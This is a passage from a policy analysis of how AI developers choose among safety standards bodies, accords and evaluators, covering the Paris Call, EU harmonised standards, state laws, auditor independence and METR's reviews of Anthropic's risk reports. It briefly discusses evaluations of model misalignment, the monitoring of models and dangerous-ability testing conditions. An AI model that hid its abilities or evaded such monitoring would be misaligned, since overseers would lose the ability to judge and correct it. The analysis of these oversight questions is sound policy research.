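Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord and circulated the draft, according to Semafor and Politico reports summarised in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). He had discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson when they sat together at a state dinner, and Huang helped to gather support. Earlier that month, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) had reported that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the standards body.

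On these accounts a company opposed a demanding arrangement and then wrote an easier one, which is close to forum shopping. The case is incomplete in three respects:

- **The tightening.** The draft executive order would have created new oversight, but Trump never issued it. As with ETSI's patent rule of 1993, nobody ever had to escape it.
- **The work.** The accord and the planned authority overlap without being substitutes. A company that hires an auditor under the accord still needs to know what the auditor should test and who is qualified to do it, and the authority would answer those questions. The three companies planning the authority also signed the accord.
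- **The motive.** The reports rely on unnamed people, though Politico cited five of them. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and something the whole industry could agree to.

The accord requires less than a body with federal oversight would have. It has no common tests, no shared definition of a serious incident and no outside authority to certify auditors. Zuckerberg's explanation is also plausible, because six rivals can agree on one page much sooner than on a testing standard.

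Drafts and letters could show which explanation is better. If Meta wrote to the White House that an industry accord would make the executive order unnecessary, that would directly tie the accord to the tightening. So would an early draft with common tests that Meta later removed. The connection would be weaker if Meta had proposed audits of this kind before the dispute over the order began. Some of this correspondence will take years to appear, since the public generally cannot request a president's records until five years after the president leaves office.

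Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but did not sign it. Both had signed the far more detailed EU code. A company's refusal to sign a weak commitment is therefore poor evidence that it wants to avoid strong ones.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its first signatories were six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Google, Meta and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

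The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, and to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. That format would help outsiders compare developers' results, which they cannot easily do today. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use.

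The promises on outside testing are much looser. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could sign without changing anything it does. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA told the press that it was too weak.

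The Call also leaves the choice of venue open. Signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". Governments could recognise different standards, some stricter than others, and a developer would keep its promise by meeting whichever its own authorities had recognised.

| Company | EU code, safety chapter | White House accord | Paris Call | Planned standards authority |
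|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Planner |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Planner |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Not signed | Planner |
| Microsoft | Signed | Not signed | Signed | No reported role |
| Amazon | Signed | Not signed | Not signed | No reported role |
| xAI | Signed | Signed | Not signed | No reported role |
| Meta | Not signed | Signed | Not signed | Reportedly opposed |

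A wish to avoid testing doesn't easily explain Google's absence from Paris, since Google had already signed the EU code, which requires much more, and was helping to plan a new standards body. It may have preferred to stay close to the US government's position or to focus on the new body, but neither Google nor Meta appears to have explained its decision publicly.

Meta's record is more consistent. It declined the EU code and the Paris Call, reportedly opposed the standards body, and signed only the accord that its own chief executive had drafted. Meta could be avoiding outside requirements altogether, or it could object specifically to European rule-making and to rules written by its closest rivals. Its conduct under the accord will help show which explanation is right, because a company that objects on principle to other people's rules should still be willing to hire a demanding auditor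 and publish the findings.

The two companies refused to sign the Call, but neither took the same work elsewhere in response. The White House accord came six weeks earlier, so it cannot have been a way to avoid the Call.

The list of signatories was still changing after the meeting. The Dutch government's version lists nine governments, including the newly added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. It omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI and adds "verification" to the areas where the signatories want quick results. No evidence connects these two changes, and Sakana's omission may be clerical. Establishing a link would require the dated drafts and the company's comments on them.

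### Anthropic's pause commitments

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy the commitments to pause development even if its rivals did not. This weakened Anthropic's requirements for itself, but it was not a change of venue, because no standards body had written the commitments and Anthropic did not take them to one.

The change still matters for standards because several venues build on developers' own policies. The EU code, which Anthropic signed, still binds it to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, but Anthropic writes the criteria for that judgement. The planned authority intends to turn developers' voluntary promises into standards, and a promise a developer has already withdrawn is less likely to become one. A company can therefore lower a venue's requirements by editing its own policy, without leaving the venue or arguing with anyone in it.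 Comparing dated versions of these policies would reveal such changes, which a search for projects that moved between standards bodies would miss.

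## How binding law narrows or widens the choice of venue

Developers can choose freely among voluntary standards, but laws affect what they gain from each. Under the EU AI Act, standards that the European Commission has requested and approved have a legal advantage over all others. California and New York let large developers write their own safety frameworks and explain which standards they use. Some laws also contain an equivalence clause, which treats compliance with one set of rules as compliance with another.

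### The European route

A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request to give detail to an EU law. For high-risk AI systems the process has five steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three European bodies, with a list of subjects and a deadline. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC.
2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the text, and the national bodies comment and vote on it.
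3. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, which at this point is as voluntary as any other.
4. The Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions.
5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

Citation gives the standard its legal weight, known as a presumption of conformity. The presumption applies only to the legal requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", as the European Commission's 2025 request puts it. A company that follows a quality management standard must therefore still show that its system is accurate, secure and open to human oversight.

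A company may also prove compliance without following a harmonised standard. It could, for instance, offer a certificate under an ISO standard as evidence, but a regulator would not have to accept it. Following the harmonised standard is therefore safer. A lenient consortium cannot offer the same legal protection, because the Commission decides which bodies to ask for harmonised standards.

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, when the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that departs from the request or neglects fundamental rights. It can do so only if it also has no prospect of citing a suitable standard within a reasonable time. Following common specifications creates the same presumption of conformity as following a cited standard, and a company that does not follow them must show that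 its own solution is at least equivalent.

### Late standards and a postponed law

The AI standards were late from the start. Their revised deadline was August 2026, the same month as the start of the high-risk duties, and slides from the Council of the EU projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of that year. Even if JTC 21 had kept to this plan, companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards before the law required compliance.

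The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. The Commission's part therefore took about three months, far less than the drafting.

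By then the EU had postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to begin. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in standards, common specifications, guidance and the appointment of national authorities.

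Slow drafting therefore helped delay the law, and a company that wanted this result would not have needed to leave JTC 21. How much it could gain depends on how the law sets its start date. According to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, the Commission proposed in November 2025 that the duties should start a transition period after standards became available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Under that rule, each month of delay in the committee could have delayed the law by a month, up to the final date.

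The Parliament and the Council instead fixed the dates. Late standards now mostly hurt the companies that have to comply, because the duties will apply whether or not a presumption of conformity is available. A company gains from further delay to the standards only if legislators postpone the duties again, which they may do, having done it once.

Systems launched during the extra 16 months can also stay exempt from the duties for years after the postponement ends. A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling that type and model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives a company with a finished product more reason to want delay than one still designing its product.

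None of this proves that anyone delayed the work deliberately, even in the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. Comparing firms' objections in JTC 21 with their lobbying for postponement would help, but outsiders cannot do this while the committee keeps its participants' names secret. Even deliberate delay would be an abuse of voice within the committee rather than forum shopping, because no work would have moved to another standards body.

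This postponement did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, including frontier models. Companies can rely on the code of practice to show that they meet those duties, but the European Union confirms that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Act also allows for harmonised standards for these duties. If the Commission requests one on testing frontier models, its choice of standards body will matter more than any developer's choice.

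### Frameworks that developers write themselves

California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same words, and a similar Illinois law adds independent audits from 2028.

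| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how the company "handles" each subject |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened |
| Duty that a federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with a copy to the state |
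| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The two provisions on standards do not name a standards body or rank the possible sources. "Industry-consensus best practices" could include a report by the Frontier Model Forum. A developer that dislikes an ISO draft can cite the Forum's advice instead, and neither provision requires the replacement to be as strict. This design leaves more room for forum shopping than the European one.

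The law may encourage vague commitments. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, so each precise requirement it copies from a strict standard adds another way to break the law. A company takes less legal risk by promising "appropriate testing informed by industry practice" than by promising fifty attempts at each task with specified tools. The small size of the penalties limits this effect, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

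Publication still has a benefit, because in Lerner and Tirole's model a sponsor cannot profit from an overly lenient certifier if users know how lenient it is. Published frameworks let customers, insurers and researchers see which standards a developer relies on. Both laws also require a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. A company that replaced a demanding standard with a weaker one would therefore leave a dated record and a stated reason, evidence that most of the historical cases lack.

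### Equivalence clauses

California's final law allows much less substitution than OpenAI had requested. Under its equivalence clause, developers can substitute only federal rules, and only for the duty to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury. A developer must still publish a framework even if it has signed the EU code or a testing agreement with NIST's AI centre.

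California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is meant to address catastrophic risk and whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. Once a developer declares that it will follow the federal rule, complying with it counts as complying with the state's reporting duty, and breaching it also breaches state law. If the federal rule becomes too weak, the office must withdraw the designation.

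Because the clause includes guidance documents, California could enforce a voluntary federal text against a developer that chose to follow it. This reduces the gain from choosing the federal option. The clause still depends on an office's judgement of what "substantially equivalent" means, and federal guidance could change faster than the office reviews it.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, has a matching clause and also requires developers that use the federal route to send copies of their reports to the state. The states' different deadlines would limit a developer's options, because a federal rule that allowed ten days for a report would satisfy California's time limit but would hardly be equivalent to New York's 72 hours. Unless a federal law overrode the state ones, a developer operating in both states would still have to meet the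 shorter deadline.

The Digital Omnibus created its own equivalence clause for AI in regulated products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing EU product law gives equal or better protection, so that companies can skip the matching duty in the AI Act. The clause forbids lowering the overall level of protection. The change goes further for machinery, where the AI requirements will move into the machinery law, although manufacturers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards until separate ones exist.

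These European provisions could shift work from AI specialists to committees for particular products, but the Commission decides what counts as equivalent and works within a single body of law. A clause that accepted any "recognised industry standard" would largely let the industry decide. It would also give developers a strong reason to set up a lenient body and seek recognition for it.

### International standards in trade law

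The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires a government that regulates goods to base its rules on a relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. A regulation that follows the standard is harder for other members to challenge as an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

A dispute over canned fish shows how this can weaken a domestic rule. The EU allowed only one species, found mainly in European waters, to be sold as sardines. An international food standard let producers sell related species under names such as "Pacific sardines". Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the EU should have based its rule on the international standard.

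A developer could try to use the same rule against a strict AI law. If ISO published a lenient standard for testing AI models, a government friendly to the developer could argue that other governments had to base their regulations on it. The defending government would reply that the standard was inappropriate for the aim of its law. The EU could say this about ISO/IEC 42001, because of how that standard defines risk.

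A venue's status matters. In 2000 a WTO committee agreed on principles for bodies that write international standards, including openness, transparency, impartiality and consensus. The Frontier Model Forum, which only frontier developers can join, would struggle to meet them. A consortium in that position would have reason to take a finished text to ISO, as OASIS did with OpenDocument, to obtain a status it could not confer itself.

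For now this constraint on AI law is weak. The agreement covers goods, but most people use AI models over the internet, and trade lawyers would usually treat that as a service, which falls under looser rules. The Appellate Body has also been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so a losing government can leave a case unresolved by appealing.

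### Competition law and closed groups

Competitors who agree on a standard also agree on what they will and will not sell, and such an agreement would otherwise raise concerns under competition law. Courts usually accept these agreements because standards can make products safer and more compatible, but they are less tolerant when a few firms control the process.

The leading US case, *Allied Tube* (1988), concerned electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. In 1980 a private association was about to vote on whether to allow plastic conduit in its electrical code, which many state and local governments had adopted as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a plastic conduit manufacturer's right to damages. It said that private standards can benefit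 competition if the procedures for setting them keep members with an economic interest from biasing the result.

A 2004 US law gives standards bodies with open and balanced procedures some protection in antitrust cases. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards work against the harm, and a body that has notified the authorities pays only actual damages rather than triple damages. The law does not extend this protection to the companies that take part. The European Commission's guidelines are similarly favourable to standards when anyone affected can join, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access to the standard is on fair terms.

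The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start in a weaker position under competition law because three leading developers are designing it. Wider membership and independent votes would reduce the legal risk. Openness protects competition but does not guarantee safety. A lenient standard that excludes nobody may raise no competition concern, while a strict one that keeps a rival's model off the market might lead to a lawsuit. Competition law could therefore make a cautious group of companies prefer weaker requirements.

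#### The slowdown lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the case centres on the events of 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

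*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the complaint as built from the companies' public statements. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several developers acknowledged competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The difference between publicly expressing support and agreeing to act is likely to be central to the case.

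The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among competitors, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation. A standard that only describes how to test a model is less open to this objection than a promise to delay new models. But if members of a standards body agreed not to release any model that failed its test, the standard would also restrict what they could sell. The members would then need to show that the test addressed a real danger and that a less restrictive rule would not have worked.

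#### The debate over an exemption

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, which asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. By October the request had apparently grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described companies seeking a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building a barrier against rivals.

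Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the exemption request a ruse and proposed ways to structure safety talks without an exemption. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argued that existing law allows developers more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

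Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but wanted clearer guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the contributors, but it had no obvious reason to favour opponents of an exemption for large companies. Guidance is badly needed because the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation among competitors in December 2024. The agencies were working on an update in July 2026, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

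A company can already ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department can later replace the letter, as it did with the IEEE's, and the letter does not stop private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, from suing. Only legislation could reliably prevent those suits, so the case for an exemption is stronger for agreements to withhold models than for ordinary work on testing methods.

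An exemption for any "safety agreement" would give a closed group of developers the same protection as an open standards body, and so less reason to admit outsiders. Limiting the exemption to work done in a body with public drafts, balanced votes and government observers would give developers a strong reason to use one.

### A legal minimum

One remedy is to let companies choose a standard but set a legal minimum that every standard must meet. In the worked example of Lerner and Tirole's model, suppose the law bars any product whose hidden quality is below 0.3. The sponsor in the middle row then has at most a 35% chance of reaching the market, so it gains nothing by finding a more lenient certifier.

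The LTE-U dispute is the best historical test of a legal minimum. Europe and Japan required equipment to listen before transmitting, which limited forum shopping even though no law specified which standards body to use. The requirement also influenced products in countries that had not adopted it.

That minimum worked partly because a laboratory can check whether a device listens before it transmits. A rule that AI developers must test "adequately" would leave nearly every important decision to the venue. A useful minimum would specify which dangers to test for, how many attempts testers must make, and which tools they must use. It would also require developers to test with safeguards switched off and to report failures. The law would still need to define an unacceptable result, or a developer could run a demanding test and release the model whatever the score.

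New York came close to a rule of this kind. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 because it barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The New York State Senate's final text replaced that version with disclosure and reporting duties. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

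ARI also proposed that federal agencies should be able to start a formal standards process and require companies to follow the resulting standard, including minimum safety measures. The US wiretapping law is a precedent because it let the FCC add requirements to the industry's own standard. An AI agency with this power could let developers write most of the text and intervene when they left out a necessary test, but it would need enough technical staff to notice the omission.

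### A single named standard

A law that requires everyone to follow one named standard leaves almost no room for forum shopping, because another body's endorsement has no legal value. It also makes results easier to compare. But if legislators name a fixed edition, developers may be running outdated tests within a year. If they name whichever edition is newest, a private body can change the law without a public vote.

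US federal agencies that refer to a private standard in a regulation must name a particular edition, and the EU also cites dated editions. A standard named in AI regulation would therefore suit the parts of an evaluation that change slowly, such as record-keeping, the independence of testers and the format of results. A public institute could update the test questions and tools separately, much as Roberts and Ziosi propose.

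The common objection to relying on one venue is that it may be slow, captured or wrong. JTC 21 has already been slow, and the preamble to the Digital Omnibus lists the fallback, common specifications, among the things that were also late. A fallback is useful only if it is ready before the deadline, so the Commission could start drafting common specifications when a committee misses an early milestone and drop them if the committee catches up.

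Companies have more reason to capture a standards body when its standards have legal force. The steel companies packed one meeting because governments across the United States used the electrical code. However, a single venue is easier to watch than nine, and a government can attach conditions, such as public drafts, to the venue's legal role. The Commission's check before citing a standard is another safeguard, but it is less reliable for AI than for older technologies because few people outside the AI developers can judge whether a test is demanding enough.

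A standards body can also make an honest mistake or exclude a good product, as Fra.bo claimed had happened when its copper fittings failed a German test. In 2012 the EU's highest court ruled that the private body behind the test had to respect the rules on free movement of goods, because German law treated products it certified as compliant. In 2024 the court found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, which form part of EU law. A consortium whose standard has no legal role faces less of this scrutiny.

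The EU protects against mistaken standards mainly by letting developers prove compliance in another way. A developer with a better test can use it without waiting for the committee to agree. Weaker methods can also get through if regulators accept them too easily, so the developer should have to prove that its method finds at least as many dangers as the official one. For a test of dangerous abilities, this could mean running both methods on the same model and explaining every failure that only the official test found.

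## Choosing the evaluator once the standard is fixed

A law can set one standard for every developer and still let each one choose who runs the tests and under what conditions. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that a model must work out by playing, without instructions. It did so only with a special setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to figures from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

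The setups differ in their harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it remembers between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the previous version of the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness but never fell below 96.7% with the adapter.

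The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, without naming the harness. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 was ahead on the standard setup, with 79%.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. Both aims are reasonable, but developers have an interest in which score people quote. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on the official test, which discarded its reasoning after each action. The Decoder reported that OpenAI reran the test with its own settings and claimed a better result than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, then advertised the 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from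 a harness, not the model* could correct the impression this gave because ARC Prize had published both scores on launch day.

### The conditions of a safety test

Developers want high scores on reasoning tests but benefit from low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, which can mean fewer safeguards and an earlier release. Suppose a rule required extra protection for any model that scored above 80% on a test of dangerous abilities. A model with GPT-6.2's two scores would be exempt if tested with the minimal setup but covered if tested with the generous one. The generous setup would usually be the right one here, because a determined attacker will use the best tools available.

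The number of attempts can matter as much as the harness. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt, it will usually fail a test that allows only one attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 40% over ten attempts and 92% over fifty. An evaluator who reports the average success rate and one who reports whether the model ever succeeded would describe the same fifty attempts very differently.

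Tools and prompting also affect the result. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a third harness that let it run its own code, and the model wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. A safety evaluator who gives a model only a text box will not find out whether it can build similar tools for a cyberattack. Careful prompting takes specialists time, so an evaluator on a tight budget may underestimate a model without meaning to.

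A developer may also give the evaluator an early version of a model, or one with its safeguards switched on, while its own staff use a stronger model. Results also become outdated quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published its reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in October and November, but its conclusions were about July's models.

The evaluator decides whatever a standard leaves open about these conditions, so a developer that chooses its evaluator can look for one whose habits produce convenient results.

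### Polluters and their auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on evaluators who depend on the firms they judge comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor. The state pollution board licensed the auditors and set the limits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

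Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years with the board's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
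- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set in advance.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random 20% of the measurements and repeated them. 
- In the second year, auditors with more accurate reports earned more.

The researchers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system. For particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, auditors had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the repeat measurements put 59% above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, a pattern that carelessness alone would probably not produce.

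Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. If emissions follow a bell curve, that would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The reduction was modest, but it happened without any change in the legal limits. The pollution board reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants reacted most. Honest reports would have reduced emissions less if the board had been unable to punish anyone.

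The plants received the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of the pooled fee or the repeat measurements. It is still unusually strong evidence about the package as a whole, because chance alone decided which plants received it.

### Credit ratings before the financial crisis

Credit rating agencies face the same pressure, because the banks that create an investment pay for its rating and can choose the agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled loans into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold them in slices. Investors treated slices with the top rating, AAA, as almost risk-free.

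One leading rating agency did not hold its customers to its own written standard. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with its model and criteria. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA, one grade lower. The agency had often made the AAA portion of a CDO larger than its model supported, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments later had the worst downgrades.

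*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), by Griffin and colleagues, tested whether banks had shopped for ratings. If a bank asks two agencies and publishes only the better rating, investments with one rating should perform worse than those with two. Instead, AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than slices rated by only one. The agencies had also raised ratings above their models' results when a rival's assumptions were more lenient, which the paper calls catering. The risk of losing business can therefore lead an evaluator to lower its requirements even if no client leaves, and a count of developers that switched evaluators would not include these cases.

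### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI developers today mostly choose their own outside evaluators. The most detailed public record concerns Anthropic, which has asked METR to review its reports on the risks of its own models. The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), drew on unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews with staff.

METR had much less information to work from in October 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers did not intend, was unlikely. It based this on a series of claims, including that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes,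 2026) judged this case solely from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude. The review would not have suited a developer that only wanted approval, but Anthropic had chosen the reviewer and could have stopped publication.

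The terms soon changed. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic could not veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

On 5 November, METR published two reports based on wider access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated research, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, and it removed most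 of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence.

The dispute over research speed shows why a reader might want the unredacted version. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. The public statement was consistent with that number, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

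Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who have legal powers that METR lacks.

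These objections are serious, but METR's published findings count against the idea that it simply approves what it sees. METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR also says it does not take payment from AI companies for evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It depends on developers mainly for access. Even an independently funded evaluator loses the chance to examine a developer's next model if it loses that developer's trust.

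Other developers have also given METR access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Meta took part although it had refused to sign the EU code, so it does not avoid every outside evaluation. The pilot was voluntary, so any of the companies could decline to take part in another.

### Compulsory audits

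Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its effect will depend on who qualifies as independent, who chooses the auditor and who pays, the same issues that arose in Gujarat.

A ban on financial ties would exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but not one that hopes to keep a large client. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required each developer to hire its own auditor. If Illinois audits work the same way, they will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where the auditors also had official licences.

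US rules for auditing company accounts offer a compromise. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor, though the company still pays. The act also created a public board that inspects auditors' work. The White House accord includes a directors' committee modeled on this one but has no equivalent inspections.

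An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework can give a clean report even if the framework promises little. Checking whether the framework controls the danger takes far more technical judgement and leaves more room for leniency.

### Competing private verifiers

Some reformers want several private verifiers to compete for developers' business under a public licence. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators that could show they achieved them. Each company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators.

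California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, applied a similar idea to AI. In its original form, the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. A certified developer would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from an organisation that did its job badly.

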